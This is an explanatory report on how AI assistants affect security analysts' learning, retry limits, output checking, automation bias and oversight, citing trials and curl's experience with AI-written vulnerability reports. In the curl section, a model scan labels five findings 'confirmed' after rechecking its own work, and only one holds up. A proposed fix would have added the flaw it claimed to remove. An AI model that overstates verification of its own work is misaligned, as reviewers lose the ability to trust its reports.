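*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI's effect on learning. Shen and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which sells an AI programming assistant, so the unfavourable result is against their employer's commercial interest. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 mostly junior engineers learned to use a programming library that was new to all of them. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

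Engineers with AI were not significantly faster on average, and they understood less. *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development*, a set of notes by divyavanmahajan (2026), gives average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though it is widely reported as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging.

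That result is worrying for anyone who expects junior staff to check an assistant's output. The Decoder offers a possible reason. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and dealing with those errors apparently helped them understand the library.

The engineers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been keener to learn or better at programming.

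Other studies also find that good results with AI can hide weak learning:

- In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI took about half as long on one task, 5.9 minutes against 11.4. Immediately afterwards, 48% could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those who had worked without it.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had never asked. Their results with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, though, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

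In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a later test without it. The control group's scores rose by about one standard deviation over the session, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller benefit remained a week later. However, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the initial difference may not reflect learning.

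*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes a similar split within both the favourable and the unfavourable results. In the trial where AI helped, most of the gains went to students who asked for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

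Again, people mostly chose how to use the AI. Tompkins and colleagues cite better evidence from a large study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on unaided exams than students with no access. They say the study also found that a more carefully designed tutor could reduce the harm. This suggests that the type of help matters, not just the type of person who asks for it.

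### Training analysts who will have to check the work

Novices on security teams who never investigate alerts by hand may not learn to recognise a bad investigation. The debugging results support this concern, since finding faults was the skill that suffered most. Experienced staff may be at risk too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes during that time may explain the drop.

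But the phishing and intrusion experiments in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* suggest that people can also learn to do such work from AI. User 21 solved problems they could not have solved without it. Banning assistants for new analysts would remove a useful way to learn, and nobody has shown that analysts need years of manual work before they can check an assistant's work.

The most sensible conclusion is that novices should do some of each type of work by hand and use AI mainly for explanations while they are learning. None of the learning trials above followed security analysts on the job, so a team should treat the following programme as a starting point and measure whether it works:

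1. **Begin without the assistant.** For each common type of alert, new analysts investigate perhaps ten closed tickets by hand, including some real intrusions. No study says how many are enough.
2. **Think before asking.** The analyst writes down a likely explanation and the next step before opening the assistant. Tang and colleagues suggest something similar for student competitions, where the assistant would ask for the learner's reasoning before it revealed a hint.
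3. **Ask for hints and explanations first.** The analyst then tries a similar ticket alone. As the analyst improves, the assistant should give less specific help.
4. **Practise writing briefings.** Two analysts brief the assistant separately on the same closed ticket, compare what it did and work out which facts made the difference. This is especially useful for experienced analysts who are new to AI.
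5. **Explain the result.** In a later brief, Hack The Box recommends that practitioners "explain, test, and validate" work they have done with AI. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, likewise recommend that competitions with AI require evidence for each solution, with different scoring for different levels of autonomy. For the sign-in alert, an analyst should be able to say which log entry would have changed the verdict.
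6. **Look for planted mistakes.** Give analysts drafts from the assistant that contain known errors, such as a search of the wrong hour, mixed with drafts that are correct. Otherwise they may learn to reject everything.

Managers should test all analysts, including experienced ones, without the assistant before the training, soon afterwards and again a few weeks later. Each test should use new tickets, because an analyst who can correct a familiar mistake may not notice a different one. If someone's results improve with the assistant but not without it, that person needs more practice by hand before being responsible for checking its work.

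## Deciding when to stop an attempt and how to redirect it

By the time an analyst notices the signs of a loop, they have already lost some time. A stop rule limits the loss because it applies even when each step looks reasonable. On its blog, Hack The Box advises companies to document "stop conditions for loops" before they deploy more agents, but it doesn't suggest any.

### A stop rule for a two-hour task

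The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst could do a task unaided in 120 minutes. With an assistant, each try takes 10 minutes, including the time to write the request and check the answer. There is a 60% chance that the assistant's approach can work on this task. If it can, each try has a 40% chance of success. If it can't, every try fails. The analyst doesn't know which case applies.

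Another try costs 10 minutes and saves 120 if it succeeds, so it pays as long as

chance that the next try succeeds × 120 > 10

The first try has a 24% chance of success (0.6 × 0.4), so it easily passes this test. But each failure makes it less likely that the approach can work. Imagine 100 such tasks. The approach can work on 60 of them, and the first try solves 24 of those. That leaves 36 tasks that the approach could still solve and 40 that it never will, so the chance that it can work has fallen to 36 in 76, or 47%. After *n* failures, the chance is

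*w*ₙ = *w*(1 − *p*)ⁿ ÷ [*w*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *w*]

where *w* is the initial chance that the approach can work (0.6) and *p* is the chance that a try succeeds if it can (0.4).

| Failures so far | Chance that the approach can work | Chance that the next try succeeds | Average saving from the next try, before its 10-minute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 24% | 28.8 minutes |
| 1 | 47% | 19% | 22.7 minutes |
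| 2 | 35% | 14% | 16.8 minutes |
| 3 | 24% | 10% | 11.7 minutes |
| 4 | 16% | 7% | 7.8 minutes |

The analyst should stop after four failures, because a fifth try would take more time than it saves on average. Another try is worthwhile only while the chance that the approach can work is at least 10 ÷ (0.4 × 120), or 21%.

The next table gives the average total time under different limits, including the 120 minutes of unaided work whenever every try fails.

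| Stop after | Average total time |
|---|---|
| No tries (unaided) | 120 minutes |
| 1 failure | 101 minutes |
| 4 failures | 86 minutes |
| 10 failures | 103 minutes |
| 15 failures | 123 minutes |
| 25 failures | 163 minutes |

The assistant saves 34 minutes per task when the analyst stops after four failures but adds 43 minutes when the limit is 25, although its ability is unchanged. Most of the loss comes from the 40 tasks in 100 that it could never solve, each of which takes up 250 minutes with the higher limit before the analyst gives up.

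Having a limit matters more than its exact value, since any limit from two to nine failures keeps the average time per task below 100 minutes. Even with the best limit, which is four, every try fails on 48 tasks in 100, and those tasks take 160 minutes instead of 120. A slow afternoon is therefore not a reason to change the limit.

The limit also depends on how long the task takes by hand. If it takes less than about 42 minutes, even one try isn't worthwhile. If it takes eight hours, the analyst should allow seven failures. A task four times as long justifies only three more tries, because repeated failure quickly makes success unlikely.

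### When the calculation doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that a failure reveals nothing except that the try failed. But an error message may point to the solution, which makes the next try more promising. Another failure may prove that the approach can't work, and the analyst should then stop at once, regardless of the number of tries. The calculation also assumes that each try is a new chance to succeed. An assistant that repeats the same mistake in different words runs out of useful tries sooner than the calculation predicts.

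Running several attempts in parallel can save time. If the analyst starts four independent attempts at once and can check them all within the same 10 minutes, the average total time falls from 86 minutes to 67. If checking each result takes five of the 10 minutes and the analyst has to check them one at a time, the average falls only to 77. When an agent runs unattended while the analyst does other work, only the time the analyst spends on the attempt counts as lost.

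Some people can't do the task unaided, so finishing it themselves in 120 minutes isn't an option. They should compare another try with the next best use of their time, such as asking a colleague or moving to another ticket. In a 72-hour contest with no easier challenges left, continuing for hours with a small chance of success may be sensible. This may explain some of the slow solves by weaker NeuroGrid teams.

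### What longer runs achieve

In 2025, Anthropic reported on entering its model Claude in seven security competitions. In Airbnb's invitation-only contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. As at NeuroGrid, Claude may have slowed down only because it had solved the easier challenges first, and the result is too old to be strong evidence about current models.

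Newer models benefit from much longer runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each tested this on their own cyber tasks. AISI limited how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) an agent could use, while Irregular limited the number of steps. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of AISI's token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds four percentage points, the next four points take another 10 million tokens, and the four after that another 20 million. Each extra token therefore adds less, but larger budgets still helped. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

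AISI also plotted the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On difficult challenges, it fell at first as runs were allowed to go longer, because very short runs rarely succeed. It then rose as more of the spending went to runs that had already gone wrong. A team can use its own logs to find the limit on run length that takes the fewest analyst minutes per success, if it lets some runs continue well past its usual limit.

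McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models they compared on AISI's CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. They let models submit answers repeatedly on five other benchmarks. On three of these, covering software engineering, mathematics and medicine, models achieved 90% of the total gain within three or four submissions. When the models weren't told whether they were right, at least 92% of runs on those three benchmarks ended because the model started repeating itself.

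Feedback made some of the longer searches more productive. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. A security alert has no answer key, so analysts should expect an assistant's retries to help less than these CTF results suggest.

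Larger budgets brought little benefit in other security tests. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.2's solve rate stayed between 55.0% and 62.5% across a range of budgets and limits on the number of agents. A long run may also mean that the agent isn't very good at the task. On a set of defensive investigations in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used.

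These tests measure what agents can achieve, not how much analyst time they save. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10. That is cheap if the agent works alone overnight, but the analyst's time makes the run expensive if someone spends the afternoon watching it.

The limit should also allow for the length of the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Hour-long tasks need millions of tokens and week-long tasks need billions, so a single limit for every ticket would cut off the longest investigations first. Teams should also recheck their limits when they change models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release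 period, but that the useful budget has grown over time.

### Six ways to redirect an attempt

Reaching the limit doesn't have to mean giving up on the assistant. It means that the analyst should stop repeating the current approach. Suppose that the assistant investigating Maria Costa's sign-in from Lisbon has searched the device logs four times and still can't identify the device. The analyst has six options, which usually cost more time the further down the list they are:

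1. State what has been ruled out, and how. For example, "The Lisbon device isn't on the list of registered devices. I checked by name and serial number." It is better to give the assistant a new fact than just to tell it not to repeat the search, which had no effect on the small models that Gumaan tested.
2. Ask for a rival hypothesis. The analyst tells the assistant to assume that its current explanation is wrong, suggest another, and name one check that would tell them apart. Perhaps the searches found nothing because the device logs for that morning haven't arrived yet.
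3. Restart with a short summary. A new conversation should contain the goal, the facts that the analyst has confirmed, and the searches that failed. It should leave out the assistant's earlier theories.
4. Repair the environment. If the assistant's account can't read the device logs, no rewording will help. Someone has to grant access or export the records.
5. Supply missing information. The logs can't show that Costa lent her old phone to her son, who is in Lisbon. The analyst has to phone her and ask.
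6. Take the task back. The analyst keeps the confirmed facts and finishes by hand, which may take less than the original 120 minutes.

The analyst doesn't have to try these options in order. If the last three steps all ended in permission errors, the problem is the environment, and the first three options would waste time.

The earlier calculation also applies to this choice. A one-minute message followed by a 10-minute try takes 11 minutes, so it is worth sending if it has at least a 9% chance of saving the remaining 120 minutes. A half-hour repair followed by one try needs a 33% chance. A new fact or a working tool can justify starting the count again, but the analyst should also set a limit for the whole ticket. Otherwise, each change of direction could lead to four more tries.

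### When a restart helps

Restarting is the hardest of these options to judge because it discards useful work along with the mistakes. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) tested clearing the conversation, an established remedy for failed debugging, on programming models. More recent studies differ on when it helps.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long agent sessions with repeated fresh starts on 14 open-ended problems where a solution can always be improved, such as packing shapes more tightly. Among eleven independent attempts of equal length, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of any ten beats the eleventh 10 times out of 11. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens in one session therefore has to beat a single attempt more often than that to gain anything from continuing its earlier work.

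Several agents did better at first, but their advantage disappeared in longer sessions. On one packing problem, the turning point came at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting a 100-million-token budget into three sessions. By the researchers' ratings, the three sessions would produce a better solution than one long session about 82% of the time, and than ten short sessions about 89% of the time. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that agents commit early to one idea and then mostly refine it.

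In a programming contest that the researchers recreated, the agents' progress leveled off within runs of up to three days, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook them. The comparison probably favors people because it leaves out contestants who got stuck and finished lower.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found less support for restarting. The study used 147,002 recorded runs of programming agents to test whether software could recognise a failing run after 20,000 tokens. The software did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one on the same task. In 216 of the 224 configurations tested, letting the run continue solved more tasks at a lower cost than restarting did.

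The two studies are compatible because they cover runs of very different lengths. Srinivasan and colleagues mostly examined restarts early in short runs, while Liu and colleagues found that restarting helped only after tens of millions of tokens. An unpromising start is therefore a poor reason to abandon an attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that different attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way. If an assistant has failed a task several times, another identical attempt will probably fail too, so the analyst should change something before restarting.

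A restarted agent's success also depends on what it carries over from the stopped run. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small model to stop programming runs that seemed likely to fail. The agent solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts and 66.8% when it restarted from nothing. The rate rose to 71.8% when the restarted agent could inspect the earlier run's code changes and choose whether to use them. Wang and colleagues avoided long written summaries because they had noticed that these tied the new run to the old one's faulty reasoning. In a security investigation, the equivalent is to pass on log entries and query results, marked as unchecked where necessary, and leave out the assistant's interpretation of them.

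The analyst also has to decide how far back to restart. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used language models to identify the mistake in failed programming runs, then restarted the agent from different points to see how often it succeeded. In 66% of cases, the step a model identified had not made success less likely. Restarting there didn't help, but restarting from the point these restart tests identified raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%.

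An analyst with one ticket can't run dozens of trial restarts, but can look for a mistaken assumption made before the first visible failure. In the earlier example of the clocks set two hours apart, the first visible failure was an empty search, but the mistake was in the briefing. Restarting from the search would have kept that mistake.

### A rescue by three short interventions

Tang and colleagues describe a case in which human guidance helped an agent solve challenges it had failed to solve alone. The best autonomous agent in their campus competition had solved 12 of the 17 challenges. The researchers asked its developers to revisit the other five in a mode they call "pair hacking", in which the agent does most of the work while a person watches and occasionally steps in. The developers solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough for first place among all people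 and agents.

One of the two was the challenge in which the agent had spent its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display. Someone experienced in that kind of work intervened three times. First, they told the agent to stop trying to run the program and study its code instead. Then they supplied a file that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading. Finally, after confirming that part of the agent's analysis was correct, they told it to look at more of the code, and it found the missing piece. The agent still did most of the analysis, but it needed a person to recognise that trying to run the program wouldn't work and to supply the blocked file.

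The five challenges were the only ones the agent had failed, so nobody had picked out the easy ones. However, the developers knew their agent well and could learn from its earlier failures before trying again. An analyst dealing with a new alert has neither advantage. Tang and colleagues also didn't rerun the agent without guidance for comparison, so it might have solved one of the two challenges without help. They don't report how long people spent watching it either. The three interventions were brief, but if someone had to follow the whole run to know when to make them, intervening may have saved little of that person's time.

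## Checking what the assistant produces

Whether or not anyone watches an assistant at work, somebody has to check what it produces. Counting that work, the time a task takes with an assistant is roughly

*T* = *b* + *w* + *c* + *e* × *r*

where *b* is the time spent briefing, *w* the time spent waiting with nothing else to do, *c* the time spent checking, *e* the chance that the output is wrong, and *r* the time needed to redo it.

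Suppose an analyst can close a ticket by hand in 30 minutes. With the assistant, the analyst spends 3 minutes briefing it, 2 waiting and 8 checking the draft. One draft in five is wrong and takes 25 minutes to redo, which adds 5 minutes on average. The total is 18 minutes, a saving of 12. If checking takes 20 minutes instead of 8, the total is 30 and the saving disappears, although the assistant is as quick and accurate as before. An assistant that answered instantly would reduce that total by only 2 minutes.

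In a CTF, the checking time *c* is close to zero because the scoring system accepts or rejects a flag almost at once. Checking a claimed vulnerability can take hours. A wrongly closed alert is worse because the analyst may not discover the mistake until the intruder causes visible damage. Time savings measured in CTFs are therefore likely to shrink in work where people have to check answers themselves.

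### Forty findings, eight of them real

Suppose an assistant scans a company's software and returns 40 possible vulnerabilities, of which 8 are real. An engineer needs 30 minutes to check each one, or 20 hours for the whole list. The same engineer could have found those 8 unaided in 16 hours, so using the assistant took four hours longer, not counting the time spent briefing it.

Whether such a list saves time depends on the share of findings that are real. If checking one finding takes *c* hours and finding one real vulnerability unaided takes *u* hours, the team breaks even when that share is

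*q* = *c* ÷ *u*

Here *c* is half an hour and *u* is two hours, so *q* is 25%. The team would have needed 10 real findings among the 40.

A quick screening test changes the result. Suppose each finding comes with a small program that should trigger the fault on an isolated copy of the software, and each program takes 5 minutes to run. Running all 40 takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If this removes 24 of the 32 false findings and none of the real ones, checking the remaining 16 takes 8 hours. The total is about 11.3 hours, nearly five hours less than unaided work, and the break-even share falls from 25% to about 13%.

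With these times, screening saves time if it removes more than one finding in six. But a real vulnerability can fail the test because the isolated copy has different settings from the live system. If that happens to one of the eight, the team finishes half an hour sooner but leaves a vulnerability in its software. Someone should therefore recheck a few of the rejected findings, starting with those that would be most serious if true.

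The comparison also assumes that both methods find the same eight vulnerabilities. An assistant may be worth the extra hours if it finds something the engineer would have missed, but it can also miss something the engineer would have found.

### AI-written vulnerability reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, have documented this problem in unusual detail. curl has over twenty billion installations by its developers' count, and anyone can report a vulnerability in it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that three or four members of the security team worked on each report, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for up to three hours. About 5% of the reports received by early July 2025 had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Even if each report took only three people half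 an hour, the team spent about 30 hours of work per genuine vulnerability.

Stenberg classified about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text. Those reports are too few to account for the 95% that were not genuine, although he suspected that AI had contributed to some of the others.

According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project finally stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities at the end of January 2026.

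A few months later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI, that slop was no longer a problem, and that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. By the same rough calculation, the work per genuine vulnerability had fallen to about 10 hours. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the team had more work in total.

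When asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied that "the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may also have helped by deterring people who sent careless reports for money. However, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better tools were at least part of the reason.

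The confirmation rate still varied a lot between batches:

| Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| All reports, first half of 2025 | about 5% |
| All reports, spring 2026 | 15–16% |
| One scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner service, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) |

The team classified 36 of the 45 rejected findings in the November batch as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all, and one as completely wrong. The proposed fix for that last one would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

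Whether AI saved the project time therefore depends on what the maintainers wanted. If they wanted a more reliable program, 41 of the 45 findings were useful. A security team looking only for security flaws would have checked nine findings for each vulnerability it found.

Even experts can find it hard to tell a bug from a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, a weekly email, describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then retracting it as "just a bug". Allowing half an hour for checking may be realistic for a clear case but far too little for one like this.

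Accurate reports did not relieve the pressure on the maintainers. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to recover, and in October it moved less serious reports to a public tracker, where others can help assess them. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated explanations. A security manager can ask the same of analysts, because a long report takes longer to check even when everything in it is true.

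### Why a model's own confirmation is weak evidence

A model can check its own findings and still report vulnerabilities that aren't real, as the Mythos scan of curl in May shows. Someone with access to the model ran the scan and sent the project the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the scan's notes on its method, the main session had rechecked every candidate against the source code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the five and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

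Rereading the code could not have settled those three, because the deciding evidence was in the documentation. A model that checks its own answer usually starts from the same context and assumptions, so it tends to miss its original errors.

A check is only as good as its ability to reject false findings, however confident its wording. Suppose the assistant reviews its own list of 40 findings and confirms all 8 real ones, but also 29 of the 32 false ones. Of the 37 "confirmed" findings, 22% are real, barely more than the original 20%. The reproduction test left 16 findings, half of which were real.

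Self-checks can still remove careless mistakes. The same Mythos scan listed about twenty ordinary bugs with what Stenberg called "barely any false positives". A second model may catch more if it receives the raw evidence without the first model's conclusion, but it could miss the same things. Neither check replaces a test whose result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

### When output grows faster than review

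The curl team was checking work from outsiders. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the same strain inside a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

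The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this. He et al. compared developers before and after they began using AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and estimated the increase associated with AI at about 46%. They are more confident of the direction than of the size, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

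The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human review also became less thorough. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while reviewers still approved about half without comment. The company now handled 310 changes for every 100 it had handled before. By these percentages, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading, and most of the extra changes were approved without comment or got no human review.

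This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are crude and can miss security flaws and problems that build slowly. He and colleagues rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline. They also regard the company as a favourable case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many newer projects, where the gains were largest.

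Public projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts may have caused it. In *On Autopilot* (2026), most AI-assisted changes closed without an explicit review. People who did not own the code, who are the most likely to miss an assistant's mistake, got such changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

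### Automation bias

A person can also review an output without testing it. Automation bias, which long predates language models, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion while giving too little weight to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research from aviation and monitoring tasks in which people missed problems because the system had not flagged them (errors of omission) and followed advice that was wrong (errors of commission). An analyst makes an error of omission by ignoring an intrusion because the assistant did not flag it, and an error of commission by disabling an innocent employee's account on the assistant's advice.

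In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. SOC analysts work under those conditions on most shifts.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine recruited people online for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. A trial with students or paid volunteers may therefore exaggerate how readily an experienced analyst will accept a wrong verdict.

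Even experts can be misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold after seeing its advice. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this understates the risk from bad advice because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

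The most direct evidence from security is Bono's phishing trial, in which a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss a malicious email. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than invented facts. One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Many were still willing to adopt the models because of competitive pressure. The paper recommends trials comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, which would also help test Hack The Box's claim about weaker teams.

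### Whether people should verify everything

For entry-level work, Hack The Box advises companies to "mandate human verification on all AI-assisted output". It also says that entry-level staff can lack the knowledge to do this, so the rule may achieve very little if they check their own work. If senior staff do the checking, they may have no time for anything else.

A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives some support for having a person review every alert. It applied different response policies to a model's verdicts on 73 attacks over two days. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks and did 76 reviews a day. When software acted on the model's confident verdicts and sent only the rest to a person, the team contained 17 attacks and did 6 reviews a day. Each additional attack contained took about nine extra reviews,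 which many teams would consider a good use of time.

The automated policy contained attacks faster, in a median of 8.9 minutes compared with 28.7, but these medians exclude the attacks each policy missed. Real reviewers may also do worse than simulated ones, because they get tired and may have already seen the model's verdict.

A team with limited time has to decide which outputs to check carefully. Suppose it receives 80 outputs a day and has four hours to check them. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the team can properly check only 20. Checking all 80 would leave three minutes for each, and a record that someone approved them all wouldn't show that the checks were rushed.

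A check is worth its time when

*c* < *e* × *d* × (*L* − *r*)

where *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, *L* is the cost in time of an error that nobody catches, and *c*, *e* and *r* have the same meanings as before. Suppose 5% of verdicts are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and fixing one that it catches takes 20 minutes. For an alert about a tablet on the guest network, where a missed error costs an hour, the check is worth only 1.6 minutes. For an alert about an administrator's account, where a missed error costs 40 hours of recovery work, it is worth up to 95 minutes. If automation bias reduces the share of errors caught from 80% to 20%, even that check is worth only 24 minutes.

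The advice to verify everything makes sense for actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and for new analysts whose work a competent colleague can check. If analysts have to verify every routine output, they are likely to approve outputs without checking them. Quick automatic tests can still cover every output, for example by confirming that each log entry the assistant cites exists.

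### Checking findings, verdicts, scripts and summaries

| Output | Evidence to demand | Who checks | When sampling is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (a claimed vulnerability) | The fault appears on an isolated copy of the version in use, and the documentation doesn't describe it as intended | Someone who knows the software | To estimate the quality of a long list, but not to call any single finding confirmed |
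| Triage verdict | Original log records and at least one fact from another system | An analyst who has formed a view first | For routine closures of low-risk alerts with a known error rate |
| Script | Correct results on data with known answers, including a case that should return nothing | The analyst who will use it, plus a colleague if it changes live systems | For repeated runs of an unchanged script on similar data |
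| Summary | A source for each important claim, and a search of the source for missing facts | Someone who worked on the case | For internal notes that nobody will use to make a serious decision |

In the earlier example of Maria Costa's sign-in alert, the assistant might conclude that the Lisbon sign-in came from her registered phone and recommend closing the ticket. The analyst should open the original sign-in record and compare its device identifier with the company's register. If they match, the analyst should still phone Costa, using the number in the staff directory, because someone may have stolen the phone. Asking the assistant whether it is sure would provide none of this evidence.

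Analysts can also reach their own decision before seeing the assistant's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. For a high-risk alert, the analyst can read the evidence, write down a provisional verdict and one reason, and only then open the assistant's draft. This uses up some of the time the assistant saves, so doing it for every ticket makes little sense.

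Asking the assistant to explain itself is less reliable. According to the same paper, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The assistant should therefore supply record numbers, exact search terms and times that the analyst can look up, instead of a longer argument for its verdict.

Scripts should be tested on data with and without what they are meant to find. If a script is supposed to find failed sign-ins, an analyst can run it on a small file containing five known failures, then on one containing none. A script that returns nothing from the first file is broken, but without that test, the analyst could take an empty result on live logs to mean that no sign-ins had failed. Before running any script, the analyst should also read every line that deletes data, changes settings or sends information elsewhere.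 The wrong fix proposed for curl is a reason to check fixes as carefully as the faults they are meant to remove.

Checking only what is in a summary will miss what the assistant left out. An incident summary can have every time and address right but omit a second affected machine. The checker should search the original records for other machines, accounts and dates before reading the summary closely.

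A team can estimate how often the assistant is wrong by checking a random sample of its outputs, but this won't catch every error. If a checker finds no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen outputs, the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, with about 95% confidence. Finding no mistakes in 60 tickets is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, or 100 wrong verdicts among 2,000 closed alerts. Random samples are even less useful for rare intrusions. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a sample of 60 has about a 94% chance of containing none. The team should therefore mix in old attacks with known answers, as in a trial on its own tickets, and count how many the assistant and its checkers miss.

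## Choosing how closely to supervise

The least a person can do to oversee an agent is review its finished output. They can also approve each step, watch the run, or step in at agreed points, all of which take time. Hack The Box blamed too little oversight for slow teams, which suggests that oversight speeds up the work. But in the campus competition, an unsupervised agent outscored most of the human teams, which suggests instead that the person is the bottleneck.

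### What each arrangement costs

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, cites interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Developers often combine them. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), their oversight starts when they configure the agent and continues through verification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's level of freedom can be a deliberate design decision, regardless of its capabilities.

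Suppose an agent investigates an alert in 40 steps over 20 minutes, and an analyst needs 8 minutes to check its report.

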